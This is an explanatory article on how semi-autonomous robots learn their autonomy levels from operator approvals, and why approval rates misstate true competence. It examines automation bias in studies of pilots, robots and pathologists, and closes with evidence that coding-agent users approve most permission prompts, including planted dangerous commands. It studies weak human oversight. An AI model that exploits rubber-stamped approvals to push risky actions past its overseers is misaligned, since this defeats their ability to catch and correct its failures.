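# Human approval as an unreliable signal of a robot's actual competence

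## What a robot learns when a person approves its action

A semi-autonomous robot, such as a delivery robot, a surgical robot or a self-driving car with a safety driver, does part of its work alone and depends on a person for the rest. Someone has to decide which actions the robot may take alone, which need a person's approval first, and which the person should do instead. Engineers can decide some of this in advance, but they cannot foresee every corridor or junction the robot will meet. Some researchers have therefore designed robots that adjust their own autonomy according to whether the operator, the person working with them, approves, refuses or overrides their actions. The robot's learned estimate of how much autonomy it should use in each situation is called its competence model.

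A robot that carries parcels between offices on a university campus might be able to push doors open but usually fail at doors it has to pull. At each closed door, it asks an operator for approval to open it, and the operator looks at the camera picture and answers yes or no. After a few weeks, the robot has a long record of these answers. The record shows the doors at which an operator said yes. An engineer might use it to determine which doors the robot can open, but this works only if the operator is right about what the robot can do.

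### Levels of autonomy and the signals they produce

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a planning model for robots of this kind, called the competence-aware system. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) is an expanded journal version that uses a self-driving car as its running example. The same group simulated the campus robot with its doors in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020).

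The model has four levels of autonomy. In manual operation, the operator performs the action, by remote control or by walking over and opening the door. In verified autonomy, the robot must ask for and receive approval before it acts. In supervised autonomy, it acts while an operator watches and can override it. In unsupervised autonomy, it acts with no operator involved. The robot can receive four signals from the operator: approval, disapproval, override, or no feedback, which means the operator let the action run. Each level produces only some of these signals, and the two versions of the model differ slightly on which ones.

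| Level | Operator's part | Signals in the 2020 model | Signals in the journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | performs the action | none | no feedback |
| Verified | answers before the robot acts | approval, disapproval | approval, disapproval |
| Supervised | watches, can take over | override, no feedback | override, no feedback |
| Unsupervised | none required | none | no feedback, or an override if someone happens to step in |

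A robot that has only ever asked for approval before acting has no data on overrides, and a robot that works unsupervised gets little or no feedback. Approval also means something different in the journal version, where an approved action runs under supervision and the operator who approved it is supposed to keep watching.

### The parts of the model

The outcome model gives the probability of each result for each situation and action. For a push door, it might assign 0.9 to ending up in the next corridor and 0.1 to still facing a closed door. The designers supply this model, and the system does not change it. Basich and colleagues assume a fully specified model of the robot's surroundings and say that learning a better one during deployment is not their concern.

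A separate component, the autonomy profile, lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each situation. Some of these limits are permanent, such as a legal ban on autonomous driving in a school zone. Others are tentative, and the operator can relax them.

The robot learns the feedback profile, which is the probability of each operator response given the situation, the action, the current level of autonomy and the level the robot used a moment earlier. The earlier level matters because an operator who is already watching may react differently from one who has just looked up. There are also costs for the action itself, for running at a given level (such as waiting for a remote operator to answer) and for the operator's time and effort.

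A planner uses all this to search for the most efficient way to the goal, choosing actions and levels together. The person's answers can change the route as well as the level. In the journal article's simulations, the car learned to avoid downtown Amherst, Massachusetts, where pedestrians and blocked views would have required a lot of human help.

### One update, step by step

The penalties in the journal article's car simulation can easily be applied to a robot opening a door. The penalty for the operator's effort is 10 in manual operation, 2 in verified autonomy, 1 under supervision and 0 in unsupervised autonomy. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. If the robot hands the door to the operator after a refusal, each refusal carries a total penalty of 13. This example leaves out the penalties for the robot's own driving, and its outcome model predicts that the door will open.

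As in the campus simulation, the robot starts with permission for only manual and verified operation, and its feedback profile starts with even odds. At those odds, asking has an expected cost of 2 + 0.5 × 13 = 8.5, compared with 10 for manual operation, so the robot asks.

When the operator approves, the robot stores the answer with the situation, the action and the level, and updates the feedback profile. The campus simulation used a trained classifier for this, but simple counting illustrates the update. If the count starts with one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal, then after 18 real approvals in a row at push doors, the estimated chance of approval is 19 in 20, or 0.95. The planner runs again with the new estimate, and the expected cost of asking drops to 2 + 0.05 × 13 = 2.65.

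Supervised autonomy could have an even lower expected cost, but the robot has no record of the operator overriding it or staying silent at that level. At even odds of an override, the expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the current estimates give the robot no reason to move up. Basich and colleagues address this with gated exploration. The robot occasionally picks at random a level it already uses or one next to it. If it may not yet use that level, it asks the operator for permission to add it to its autonomy profile. This permission has a much wider effect than approval at the door, because it applies to every later opening of that kind.

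If the operator agrees and 18 supervised openings pass without an override, the estimated chance of an override falls to 0.05, the expected cost of supervision falls to 1.5, and the robot stops asking at push doors. The next level up is unsupervised autonomy. The journal article describes a car at this stage, which requests permission to overtake unsupervised in daylight and light traffic because overrides have become rare under those conditions. The 2020 model leaves the operator's signals out of the calculation at the unsupervised level, where the choice depends only on the outcome model and the operator's permission.

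No step in the sequence checked whether the door opened. The robot registers which corridor it is in because the planner uses that information, but the update revises only the feedback profile and a model of what the operator does after taking control. A failure can enter the feedback profile only as an override, when an attentive operator steps in because the robot is stuck.

### Competence as the least-cost level

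The formal definition follows the same logic. Write s for the situation, a for the action, L for the set of levels and λᴴ for the operator's true feedback distribution, meaning the real probabilities that the feedback profile tries to estimate. The competence of the system is then

χ(s, a) = argmin over l in L of q*(s, (a, l); λᴴ)

where q* is the total expected cost of taking the action at level l and acting optimally from then on. In words, competence is the level of autonomy that would be cheapest if the robot knew exactly how its operator responds.

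Put a pull door into this definition, with an outcome model that wrongly predicts that the robot can open it. An operator who knows better refuses or overrides 95% of attempts. Asking costs 14.35, supervision 10.5 and manual operation 10, so of the levels that involve the operator, manual is the cheapest. Now replace that operator with one who has never watched the robot at a pull door and stops only 5% of attempts. The costs are 2.65, 1.5 and 10. The competence of the system has risen from manual to supervised, with the same robot and the same door. (A correct outcome model would soften this, because repeated failures would add to the cost of letting the robot try.)

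Basich and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, the system is only as competent as the operator believes it to be. They write that the definition describes "the overall human-agent system" and measures more than the robot's technical capabilities. They chose it partly because the designer doesn't have to set an arbitrary performance score above which a robot counts as competent. It also lets the robot avoid dangers it cannot perceive, such as black ice on a pavement, without knowing why the operator keeps refusing.

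In the car simulation, the system cut its costs after fewer than 40 signals and eventually used the right level in every situation it could reach, meaning the level with the lowest cost given the simulated operator's true habits. The simulation supplied the outcome probabilities in advance. The results are good evidence that the system can learn an operator's habits, but they don't show what happens when the operator is wrong about the robot.

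### What the model assumes about the operator

The theory assumes that the operator is consistent and stationary. Consistency means that the operator gives the same answer to the same request, apart from a limited amount of noise. Stationarity means that the probabilities behind the answers do not change over time. Under these assumptions, and with enough visits to every situation, the system provably settles on its least-cost level. This proof concerns the operator's answers, not how well the robot handles doors.

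The journal article says that stationarity may fail early on, while the operator is still getting to know the robot, and recommends a training phase and published criteria for feedback. One of its simulated operators starts with a poor understanding of the car, modeled as a consistency of only 0.6 that rises by 0.1 per trip, and the system copes well. However, that operator's mistakes look like noise, which averages out. If an operator firmly but wrongly believes that the robot can manage pull doors, the mistakes are consistent and don't average out. The same problem arises when someone approves every request without looking, because that feedback is also perfectly consistent and stationary.

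In the campus study, Basich and colleagues assume that the outcome model is good enough wherever the robot may act autonomously, and that the operator understands the robot well enough to stop actions it cannot perform. This assumption about accuracy would connect approvals to success, but they admit that it may not hold in practice. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), relaxes other assumptions of the base model chapter by chapter. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) drop the assumption of a single, unchanging operator.

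Even an accurate operator can seem erratic to a robot that records too little about each situation. If the robot records only "closed door", correct answers at push and pull doors look almost random. In a similar case from the campus study, the operator's answers at closed doors are half approvals and half refusals. Once the robot takes door size into account, it finds that the operator always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones. The simulated robot began by recording only whether a door was open or closed. It then searched its unused features for those that best predicted the answers, and added door size and opening mechanism. It left out colour, although colour matched size exactly in one building.

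The search sorts features impressively, but it scores each one by how well it predicts the operator's decisions. If the operator refused red doors out of superstition, the search would keep colour as a feature.

### Permission, expectation and success

In everyday speech, "the robot can open this door" may mean that the robot has permission to try, that the operator expects it to succeed, or that it would succeed if it acted alone. An approval is direct evidence only of permission.

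The formal model contains a list of the levels that the operator will ever allow, which Basich and colleagues also describe as the operator's belief about the robot's competence. They call a system level-safe if it never uses a level outside the list, and they prove that gated exploration preserves this property. But a level-safe system can still attempt pull doors unsupervised if the operator overestimates the robot's ability to open them.

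People also refuse things they expect to go well. The journal article describes a driver who takes over from a car that is waiting, quite safely, behind an obstruction, because a queue has formed behind and the driver feels the pressure. Early data from a real prototype car point the same way. Two safety drivers' overrides correlated with different features of the situation, and none of the features predicted them well. (The authors put the ceiling at 0.4, although their own table has one correlation of about 0.55.)

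People also approve actions without any expectation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which concerns software agents, points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configured level.

People's expectations of a robot don't always match its actual success, because people draw different conclusions from what they see it do. In a study of 51 people supervising an autonomous system, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted a trust model to each person. It classed 59.2% as ambivalent in their response to the system's performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore watch the same robot at the same doors and give it different answers.

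A robot can keep separate estimates instead of combining all of this into one number. The project page for the wider research programme, University of Texas at Austin's *Introspective Autonomy*, lists two separate things that developers cannot fully foresee: the errors a robot may make and how people's confidence may change after those errors. The robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) estimates how well it can proceed alone and how much an intervention would help. It asks for help mostly when the first estimate is low, and in those cases it asks more often when the second is high.

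The door robot's parcel deliveries depend on its success rate p, the share of attempts that would succeed if it acted alone. The robot can instead count the approval rate a, the share of requests that the operator approves. Suppose p is 0.95 at push doors and 0.2 at pull doors, and an operator who has misjudged the robot approves 95% of requests at both. As long as the robot asks before acting, its feedback profile will settle near 0.95 for each, and its competence model will treat the two kinds of door alike.

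## Testing whether approvals can reveal competence

An operator who looked closely at each request would approve far fewer requests at the pull doors than at the push doors, and the robot's record would be closer to its real success rate. How much an approval reveals therefore depends on the operator's accuracy, and a short equation expresses this relationship exactly.

### The approval-rate equation

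Requests at a door fall into two groups. In a share p of them, the robot would open the door if it tried, and the operator approves these with probability q1, the correct-approval rate. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the attempt would fail, and the operator approves these with probability q0, the false-approval rate. Adding up the approvals from both groups gives the approval rate:

a = p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0

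The robot's record of answers contains only a. The other three quantities are unknown, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns. If the record shows 90% approval at some door, any of these combinations could have produced it:

| Success rate p | Correct-approval rate q1 | False-approval rate q0 | Approval rate a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
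| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| any value | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The success rate is non-identifiable from approvals alone, meaning that different values of it would produce the same data. A longer record doesn't help. Ten thousand answers would narrow a to within about 0.6 of a percentage point, but every row of the table would still fit. Only an engineer who had measured q1 and q0 in some other way could solve for p.

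In the last row, the operator's answers are unrelated to the outcome. This can happen even when the operator is diligent. If the camera picture contains no clue about which attempts will work, an operator who knows that the door opens six times in ten can approve every request, refuse every request or guess, but cannot tell the good attempts from the bad. So q1 and q0 depend on the operator, the picture and the door, and a better camera might improve them as much as a better operator would.

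Subtracting p from both sides shows where the approval rate goes wrong:

a − p = (1 − p)·q0 − p·(1 − q1)

The first term on the right counts approvals of attempts that would fail, and the second counts refusals of attempts that would succeed. Over-approval raises the approval rate relative to the success rate, and under-approval lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out. If a robot can open a door 60% of the time, someone who approves 60% of requests at random has an approval rate equal to the success rate, even though no single answer helps predict whether that attempt would succeed.

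In the campus study, Basich and colleagues assume that the operator stops any action the robot cannot perform, which in this notation means that q0 is zero. The equation becomes a = p·q1, so the approval rate can never exceed the success rate, and it equals the success rate if the operator also approves every attempt that would work. The assumption that q0 is zero makes p recoverable and supports their argument that the robot needn't learn what happens when it tries something beyond its abilities, since the operator would never let it try.

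One proposal is to give operators who don't know the answer an extra signal that would prompt the robot to gather more information before acting. This would keep honest guesses out of the approval rate, but an operator who is confident and wrong would have no reason to use the signal.

### Two doors and two operators

Door A is a light push door that the robot opens in 95% of attempts. Door B is a heavier push door that it opens in 60% of attempts. Whether door B opens depends on whether the latch has caught, which an attentive person can see in the picture. A careful operator approves 98% of the attempts that would succeed and 10% of those that would fail. A rubber-stamping operator approves 99% and 90%, respectively.

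| | True success rate | Approval rate, careful operator | Approval rate, rubber-stamping operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 95% | 93.6% | 98.6% |
| Door B | 60% | 62.8% | 95.4% |

At door B, the careful operator's rate is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.628. The rubber-stamper's is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.954. The careful operator's rates are within three percentage points of the truth at both doors, while the rubber-stamper's rate at door B is 35 points too high.

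Door B with the rubber-stamper (95.4%) now looks better than door A with the careful operator (93.6%). If the two operators cover different buildings, the robot's record will rank the doors in the wrong order.

When one person answers at both doors with the same q1 and q0, approvals rank the doors correctly as long as q1 is larger than q0. However, the gap in approval rates is the real gap multiplied by q1 − q0. The real gap of 35 points shrinks to 30.8 in the careful operator's answers and 3.2 in the rubber-stamper's. By the usual sample-size formula (5% significance, 80% power), an engineer would need about 25 requests per door to detect the gap with the careful operator and about 460 with the rubber-stamper. The second figure assumes that the rubber-stamper is equally lenient at both doors. An operator who approved 99% of requests at door B, perhaps because a refusal means walking over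 to hold a heavy door, would reverse the order again.

### The convergence theorem

The original 2020 paper and the journal article both give the same three-step proof that a competence-aware system settles on its least-cost level.

It first treats each answer as an independent draw from the operator's fixed probabilities for that situation and action. By the law of large numbers, the frequencies in the robot's record approach those probabilities. For the rubber-stamper at door B, the feedback profile approaches 95.4% approval.

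As the estimate settles, one more answer becomes less likely to change the choice of level. Basich and colleagues measure this with the expected value of sample information, which is the expected improvement in the robot's performance from receiving another answer before choosing. Once this value falls below a small threshold everywhere, the system stops exploring and uses the most efficient level it is permitted.

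If the feedback profile is nearly exact and the robot can reach the lowest-cost level, that level is the system's competence as the authors define it. The robot can reach it only if every situation and action keeps recurring and the operator is willing to allow each level on the way there from the starting level.

The proof works for any fixed set of probabilities, whether the operator is careful, careless or superstitious. In the campus study, Basich and colleagues write that the convergence result "says nothing about the quality" of the competence the system converges to. They had missing features in mind, but the remark also applies to a mistaken operator.

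The experiments measure level-optimality, the share of situations in which the system uses its competence level. In the original paper's simulations, the system came close to 100% after about 275 signals in one case and 375 in another. The campus robot also came close to 100% on random deliveries once it added the features it was missing, even though the simulated operator answered at random 5% of the time. Without the feature search, its level-optimality stayed below 40% across the situations it visited on a fixed delivery route.

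These scores measure how well the robot matches the simulated operator's habits, as the appendix to the journal article shows. Fixed rules determine the operator's answers, apart from some random noise. Where the rules call for a refusal or an override, the level scored as correct is manual operation, and everywhere else it is unsupervised autonomy. A score of 100% therefore means that the robot has reproduced the operator's rules. If someone rewrote the rules so that the operator approved every pull door, and gave the robot an outcome model that predicted those doors would open, the robot could still score 100% while failing to open most of them.

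Basich and colleagues define a "ground truth feedback function", which gives the operator's proper answer in each situation, and they call an operator consistent to the extent that the real answers match it. The term "ground truth" can mislead, because here it refers to the operator's own rule.

By this measure, the rubber-stamper can look like the better teacher. The careful operator approves 62.8% of requests at door B and refuses the rest, which looks like noise if the robot doesn't record the state of the latch. The rubber-stamper gives the same answer 95.4% of the time. The robot searches for missing features when answers look noisy, so the careful operator's answers might lead it to discover that the latch matters, while the rubber-stamper's steady approvals would not prompt a search.

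### Whether early mistakes wash out

Basich and colleagues partly answer this objection. They argue that if the robot's abilities don't change, an operator's early mistakes should give way to a stable pattern of answers as the operator watches the robot, and the system will still eventually converge to its competence.

They are right that a limited number of early mistakes will matter less as the record grows. Suppose an operator rubber-stamps the first 100 requests at door B and then becomes careful. After 900 careful answers, the expected approval rate over the whole record is 66.1%, close to the careful rate of 62.8%. In their simulation, the car learned about as quickly from the operator who improved with practice as from operators with a fixed consistency of 0.9 or 1.0. It needed roughly twice as many signals from an operator fixed at 0.8.

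But a stable pattern can still be wrong. The simulated operator improved because the experimenters moved its answers closer to a fixed rule after each trip, regardless of what the car had done. A real operator improves only by seeing results. Someone who approves a picture and goes straight to the next request may never find out whether the door opened. Someone who has mostly watched the robot at door A may expect it to perform the same way at door B. Such an operator could stay at 95.4% approval for years.

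The correction also has to come before the robot stops asking for approval. In the 2020 model, unsupervised autonomy produces no signals, so an operator who notices the mistake after the robot has reached that level has no request to refuse. Signals can also stop at the other end of the scale, under full human control. In some runs of the journal article's overtaking simulation, the car lacked the features that explained the operator's overrides and settled on full human control across much of the map, including situations where it could have driven itself. It then received no further signals. The recommended operator training would help with over-approval if trainees saw the robot fail at doors like B as well as succeed at doors like A.

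### The cheapest level at door B

An accurate outcome model would include the failures at door B whatever the operator says, so it might protect the robot. The test of this keeps the earlier costs of 2 for asking and 10 for manual operation, drops the extra penalty for a refusal, and adds 1 for each attempt and 20 for each failure. The cost of a failure includes sending someone to free the robot and open the door. After a refusal, the operator opens the door at the manual cost. The operator is remote and cannot step in while the door is moving, so the comparison leaves out supervised autonomy.

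If the robot acts unsupervised, it pays 1 for the attempt and 20 in the 40% of cases that fail, which comes to 1 + 0.40 × 20 = 9. In verified autonomy, it pays for the question, for the attempts that the operator approves, for the failures among them, and for manual work after each refusal:

verified cost = 2 + a·1 + (1 − p)·q0·20 + (1 − a)·10

For the careful operator, this is 2 + 0.63 + 0.80 + 3.72 = 7.15. For the rubber-stamper, it is 2 + 0.95 + 7.20 + 0.46 = 10.61. The table also shows what the robot would calculate if its outcome model predicted success for every attempt.

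| Expected cost at door B | Careful operator | Rubber-stamping operator |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | 10 | 10 |
| Verified autonomy, accurate outcome model | 7.15 | 10.61 |
| Unsupervised autonomy, accurate outcome model | 9 | 9 |
| Verified autonomy, model that assumes success | 6.35 | 3.41 |
| Unsupervised autonomy, model that assumes success | 1 | 1 |

If the robot has an accurate outcome model and a careful operator, it should ask before every attempt. If the operator rubber-stamps requests instead, asking costs more than doing the job by hand, and unsupervised autonomy has the lowest cost. Under the least-cost definition, the operator's carelessness therefore makes the robot competent to open door B unsupervised, even though it still fails four times in ten.

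If q1 stays at 0.98, the switch happens when the false-approval rate passes about 0.52, so asking is worthwhile at door B only if the operator catches at least roughly half of the failures. At door A, unsupervised autonomy has a cost of 2, the lowest of any level with either operator, because there are few failures to catch.

The calculation accounts for the failures the careful operator prevents, but the published equations would do so only if the robot recorded whatever the operator was looking at. In the campus study, Basich and colleagues multiply the chance of approval by a single outcome probability for the situation to calculate the result of an approved action. If the robot doesn't record the latch, this treats approved attempts at door B as failing 40% of the time, like any others. Verified autonomy then has a calculated cost of 11.37 with the careful operator and 11.05 with the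 rubber-stamper. Both figures are higher than 9, so the planner would stop asking even the careful operator, whose refusals prevent nine out of ten failures.

An outcome model that assumes success makes things worse. It sets the cost of unsupervised autonomy at 1 when the real cost is 9, so the robot will prefer that level of autonomy with any operator and will need only the operator's permission to use it.

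Requiring permission to act unsupervised is a weak safeguard if it comes from the same person who approves the robot's requests. In the journal article's simulations, the operator granted unsupervised autonomy once the likelihood of an override fell below 0.15 for general driving or 0.05 for overtaking. If the two door operators overrode attempts at door B as often as they refuse requests there, the careful operator's override rate would be 37.2%, and the robot would have to keep asking, while the rubber-stamper's would be 4.6%, low enough to pass either threshold.

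### Operators who approve too little

A distrustful operator causes the opposite error. If this operator approves 30% of the attempts at door A that would succeed and 5% of those that would fail, the approval rate is 28.8%. That is less than half the careful operator's approval rate for door B, although the robot succeeds at door A 95% of the time. Verified autonomy costs 9.46 per opening, mostly because of manual work after refusals. Unsupervised autonomy would cost 2, but the distrustful operator is unlikely to allow it.

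The convergence theorem doesn't help here because it requires the operator to be willing to allow the most efficient level. If the operator never allows it, the robot can at best settle on the most efficient level it is allowed to use.

The journal article includes an operator who approves too little, although Basich and colleagues do not present this as a failure. The simulated person called "Cautious" won't let the car drive at all on snowy nights, refuses to let it overtake in snow, and takes over at intersections on rainy nights, even though the weather has no effect on the car in the simulation. With the feature search switched on, the system learned to take the weather into account and reached 100% level-optimality in the situations it visited. It had learned to hand over control, at a penalty of 10 each time, in conditions it could have handled. Basich and colleagues explain that bad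 weather makes it harder for a person to judge what the car is doing, which is a sensible reason for a real driver to take over. But the score treats this limit on the driver's view of the road as a limit on the system's competence.

With the door costs, the two kinds of mistake add similar amounts. Approving an attempt that fails costs 21 (1 for the attempt and 20 for the failure), while refusing it would have cost 10, so the mistake adds 11. Refusing an attempt that would have worked costs 10 instead of 1, so it adds 9. If the failure cost were 200 instead of 20, as it might be when someone is standing behind the door, a false approval would add 191 and a false refusal would still add 9.

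The two errors also leave different evidence. Over-approval leads to failed attempts, which someone could count, although the competence model does not use them. When an operator under-approves, the robot makes no attempt, so nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. If the operator distrusts a capable robot, there may be very little evidence that it deserves more trust.

### The case for judging the team

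Most definitions of competence in earlier research describe how well a system performs, such as the accuracy of a classifier or the set of problems it can solve. Basich and colleagues drew instead on research on human workers, and describe a competent worker as one who knows when to work alone, when to ask for help and what kind of help to ask for. Mahmud and two members of the group later criticised the original model for treating the operator as "a stationary black box oracle". They keep the definition, but extend the convergence proof to several operators, using the same reasoning as the original proof.

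Door B shows why someone might want such a definition. A planner that used only the robot's success rate of 0.60 couldn't determine whether the robot should ask before it acts, because that also depends on the operator. The robot should ask the careful operator, who catches nine failures in ten, but stop asking the rubber-stamper, whose answers prevent too few failures to justify asking. Given the costs and an accurate outcome model, unsupervised autonomy is the best available choice with the rubber-stamper, short of finding a better operator.

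In a simulation by Mahmud and colleagues, a drone photographs four places and can ask a person to take the pictures, which the person does at least as well as the drone. A planner that ignored human cost earned a task reward of 285.8 but incurred a human cost of 178.4, for a total of 107.4. The team-level planner accepted about a quarter less task reward, 212.6, but its human cost was only 24.4, so its total was 188.2, which is clearly better by the measure its designers chose. Its level choices are useful for dividing up the work, but they are a poor guide to how well the drone takes photographs.

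*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) takes the other approach and looks for competence in the machine. It derives indicators of competency from the system's assessment of what it knows about the world and itself, and of how well it can reason about a task and carry it out. An accurate self-assessment would rate the robot at door B the same no matter who answered its requests, but a robot that assumes every attempt succeeds would wrongly give itself the highest rating there.

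The calculation at door B weakens one argument for the team-level definition, that the designer doesn't have to choose an arbitrary pass mark. Unsupervised autonomy costs less than manual operation when the success rate is above 0.55 if the failure cost is 20, or above 0.82 if it is 50. So when the operator's answers are too careless to be worth requesting, the designer's choice of failure cost sets a minimum success rate.

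## Detecting automation bias and rubber-stamping

The rubber-stamping operator in the door example approves 90% of the attempts that would fail. An operator who looks at every picture and answers every request can have a similar rate. Such a rate has several possible causes, which need different remedies. For example, a sharper camera picture helps an operator who cannot make out the latch, but not one who has stopped looking.

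### How an operator comes to approve a failing action

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence. Following a wrong output is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an error of omission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an omission error that killed a Tesla driver in 2016. The driver was watching a film when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. As an example of commission, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites the US Army's Patriot missile system, which fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War and killed three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays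 were wrong.

A robot would record these two errors as different signals. If it asks to open a door whose latch has visibly caught and the operator says yes, the operator makes an error of commission and the robot records an approval. If it pushes at the same door under supervision without any warning and the operator lets it carry on, the operator makes an error of omission and the robot records no feedback. The competence model counts both signals in favour of more autonomy.

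An error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to the person who made it. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when the person never consults that evidence, and strong when they see it but follow the system anyway. Weak automation bias is close to complacency, the drop in vigilance that occurs when a system usually works.

Operators may rubber-stamp requests, approving them by routine without examining them, for reasons unrelated to trust in the robot. An operator who receives several hundred requests an hour cannot check them all, and Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. A prompt that reads only "Open door?" gives the operator nothing to check, and an operator whose manager counts deliveries has a reason to approve. The robot's record looks the same in every case, so an engineer needs other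 evidence to identify the cause.

| Cause of the wrong approval | Clue on the screen? | What the operator did | Change to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency, or weak automation bias | yes | didn't look | make the clue quicker to check |
| Strong automation bias | yes | looked, then deferred to the robot | get the operator's judgement before showing the robot's |
| Volume, or pressure to keep work moving | yes | had no time, or a reason not to look | ask less often, remove the pressure |
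| Uninformative prompt | no | looked at what there was | show more |

Researchers disagree about why people ignore evidence in front of them. Some think people rely on an automated cue to save the effort of looking, while others think people trust the system more than its record warrants. A warning about the robot's failure rate should work well if the cause is misplaced trust, but poorly if people are saving effort.

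### Experiments with monitoring aids, robots and medical images

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students fly eight short simulated flights. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

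Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events the aid did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka adds that only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23.1% followed all six.

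On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. The result therefore fits the saved-effort account better than the misplaced-trust account. In related work that Jovchevski and colleagues review, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted commission errors when the contrary evidence was easy to see, but only weakly when people had to look for it. Trust may therefore matter most once the operator has already seen the contrary evidence.

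The aid was still useful overall. In the NASA report, the aided group gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100 and the unaided group gave 83.68, although the abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed those with it. The aid helped on the 88 ordinary events and hurt on the ones where it failed. A manager who cares about total performance would therefore keep it, but training a competence model on the operator's answers is harder because those answers are least reliable when the machine is wrong.

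Automation bias also affects professionals, who might be expected to care more than students in a laboratory. Aviation Today reports that when researchers gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message on a simulated flight, virtually all of them shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Pilots in a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tended to remember seeing confirming cues that had not been there. If an engineer asks operators how they check requests, they will describe what they believe they do, which may differ a good deal from what they actually do.

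People can defer to a physical robot too. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had each participant deal with a robot in an ordinary task, then released artificial smoke and set off fire alarms. Of 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's faulty directions, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked emergency exit, according to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Robinette spoke of "100 percent" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, but that figure may cover only part of the sample. CBS News reports that people began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency, although some still followed it.

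The evacuation result shows how far people may defer to a robot under stress, but it is weaker evidence about approvals. The participants were not supervising the robot, had no screen to check its plan on, and each made one decision in an alarming situation. A remote operator, by contrast, makes the same small decision many times in a quiet room.

A more recent experiment with trained specialists found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the patches in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall. The rate of automation bias, counted as cases in which an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, was about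 7%. An earlier review found similar rates, from 6% to 11%, in other medical specialties.

The 7% and the students' 65% measure different things. The students' figure is the share of wrong instructions they followed, for whatever reason. The pathology figure excludes cases in which the expert was already wrong before the advice, so it isolates the harm done by the advice. The false-approval rate q0 is closer to the students' figure because it counts every failing action the operator approves. Automation bias in the medical sense can therefore be low while q0 is high, if operators are bad at judging the robot with or without its help.

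### Findings of mixed or opposite effects

Time pressure shows how hard automation bias is to predict. In the pathology experiment, it did not make the bias more frequent, but the errors that occurred were larger. Rosbach and colleagues also review earlier studies, some of which found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others less.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. In a study of mammogram readings described by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. But experienced pilots made more omission errors. An engineer therefore cannot assume that giving all approval work to senior staff will lower q0.

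Operators can also be biased against automation. In a pattern known as algorithm aversion, people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes often reject its advice afterwards, even where it outperforms them. Kahn and colleagues include a case from the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system in which this kind of bias caused harm. The same operator might approve requests too readily for months, see the robot trap someone's foot in a door, and then refuse requests at every door for weeks. The approval rate would change with the operator's memory of recent accidents while the robot's success rate stayed the same.

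### Approval prompts in software agents

Much recent evidence about approval comes from coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software and run commands on a person's computer. By default, many of them ask for the user's approval before they run a command or change a file, so they are a software counterpart of verified autonomy.

The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are capable of saying no. But they may reject plans for reasons of taste, so the gap doesn't prove that they examine plans for danger.

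Anthropic also tested how often people approve a dangerous command. It recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, and were less likely to stop it late in a session. In the notation of the door example, q0 was about 0.86, close to the rubber-stamper's 0.90.

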